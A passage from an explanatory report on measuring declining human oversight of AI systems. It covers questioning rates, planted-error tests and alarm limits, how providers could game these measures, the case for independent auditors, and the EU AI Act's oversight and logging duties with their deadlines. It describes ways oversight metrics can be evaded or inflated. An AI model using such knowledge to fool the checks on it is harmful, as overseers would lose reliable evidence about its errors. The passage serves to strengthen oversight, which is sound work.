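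Limits based only on extreme values would miss most gradual declines, and people who know the limits can easily evade them. For example, a doctor who must spend at least 30 seconds on each case can open the file and look away until the time has passed.

### Gaming the measure

Providers can raise a questioning rate without improving oversight. Suppose the provider whose rate fell to 14% adds an "Are you sure?" button, and users press it in 7% of the conversations that would otherwise contain no question, which returns the rate to 20%. If the AI only repeats its answer, users may catch no more errors than before.

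Merely suggesting that users verify an answer might have a similar effect. Biswas and Lin found that the odds of a user checking or challenging an answer, rather than accepting it, were nearly a quarter higher when the answer suggested verification. The association may not be causal, and some of the extra checks were presumably useful. Still, a provider that starts adding such suggestions should treat them as a product change and reset its chart.

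A provider can also choose whichever measure looks best. If it tracks ten independent measures and none has really changed, there is still a 22% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant improvement. Pistillo and colleagues complain that companies already report on their internal use of agents sporadically, each using its own metrics. A provider that wants people to believe its figures should publish the measure, the definitions and the alarm limits before it collects the data, then report the results even if they are unwelcome.

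A company has reason to choose planted errors that produce the catch rate it wants. It benefits from a high rate if it presents human approval as a safeguard, and from a low rate if it sells automated approval.

This is the best argument for outside auditors. An auditor could choose the planted errors, keep them secret until the test and check that the company hasn't excluded awkward groups of users. Pistillo and colleagues argue that voluntary access is unlikely to be enough. They point to METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which they call the most extensive independent assessment so far. Most of the decisive evidence in it was redacted, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway. Apollo Research does this kind of testing and so has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on who does the auditing.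 Auditors whom companies choose and pay also have reason to be lenient, so ideally a regulator or another independent body should appoint them.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act comes close to making declining oversight a legal concern, but it sets no numerical threshold. Its main oversight duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit assessment or medical devices, and not to most ordinary chat and coding assistants.

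The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, reject its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, which is compatible with basing the threshold for concern on harm.

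Awareness is hard to test, however. A warning on the screen might make a reviewer aware of automation bias without helping them catch more errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, discusses how difficult the awareness requirement will be to enforce. It also criticises the Act's focus on providers, because bias depends on the context in which people use a system as well as on its design.

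According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor how the systems operate. These duties give organisations a reason to measure whether their reviewers still catch errors, though the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a method.

These obligations don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, as National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already have their own safety legislation, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS. The European Commission still has time to suggest how to measure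 oversight. Its draft guidelines of May 2026 covered only which systems count as high-risk. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on compliance would follow.

The Act's rule on records may matter most for measuring trends. Article 26 requires organisations to keep any automatically generated logs they control from a high-risk system for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months of logs is too short to compare one January with the next. An employer that deletes its logs after six months would first need to save the weekly counts, the task mix and the results of any planted-error tests, as far as data-protection law allows.
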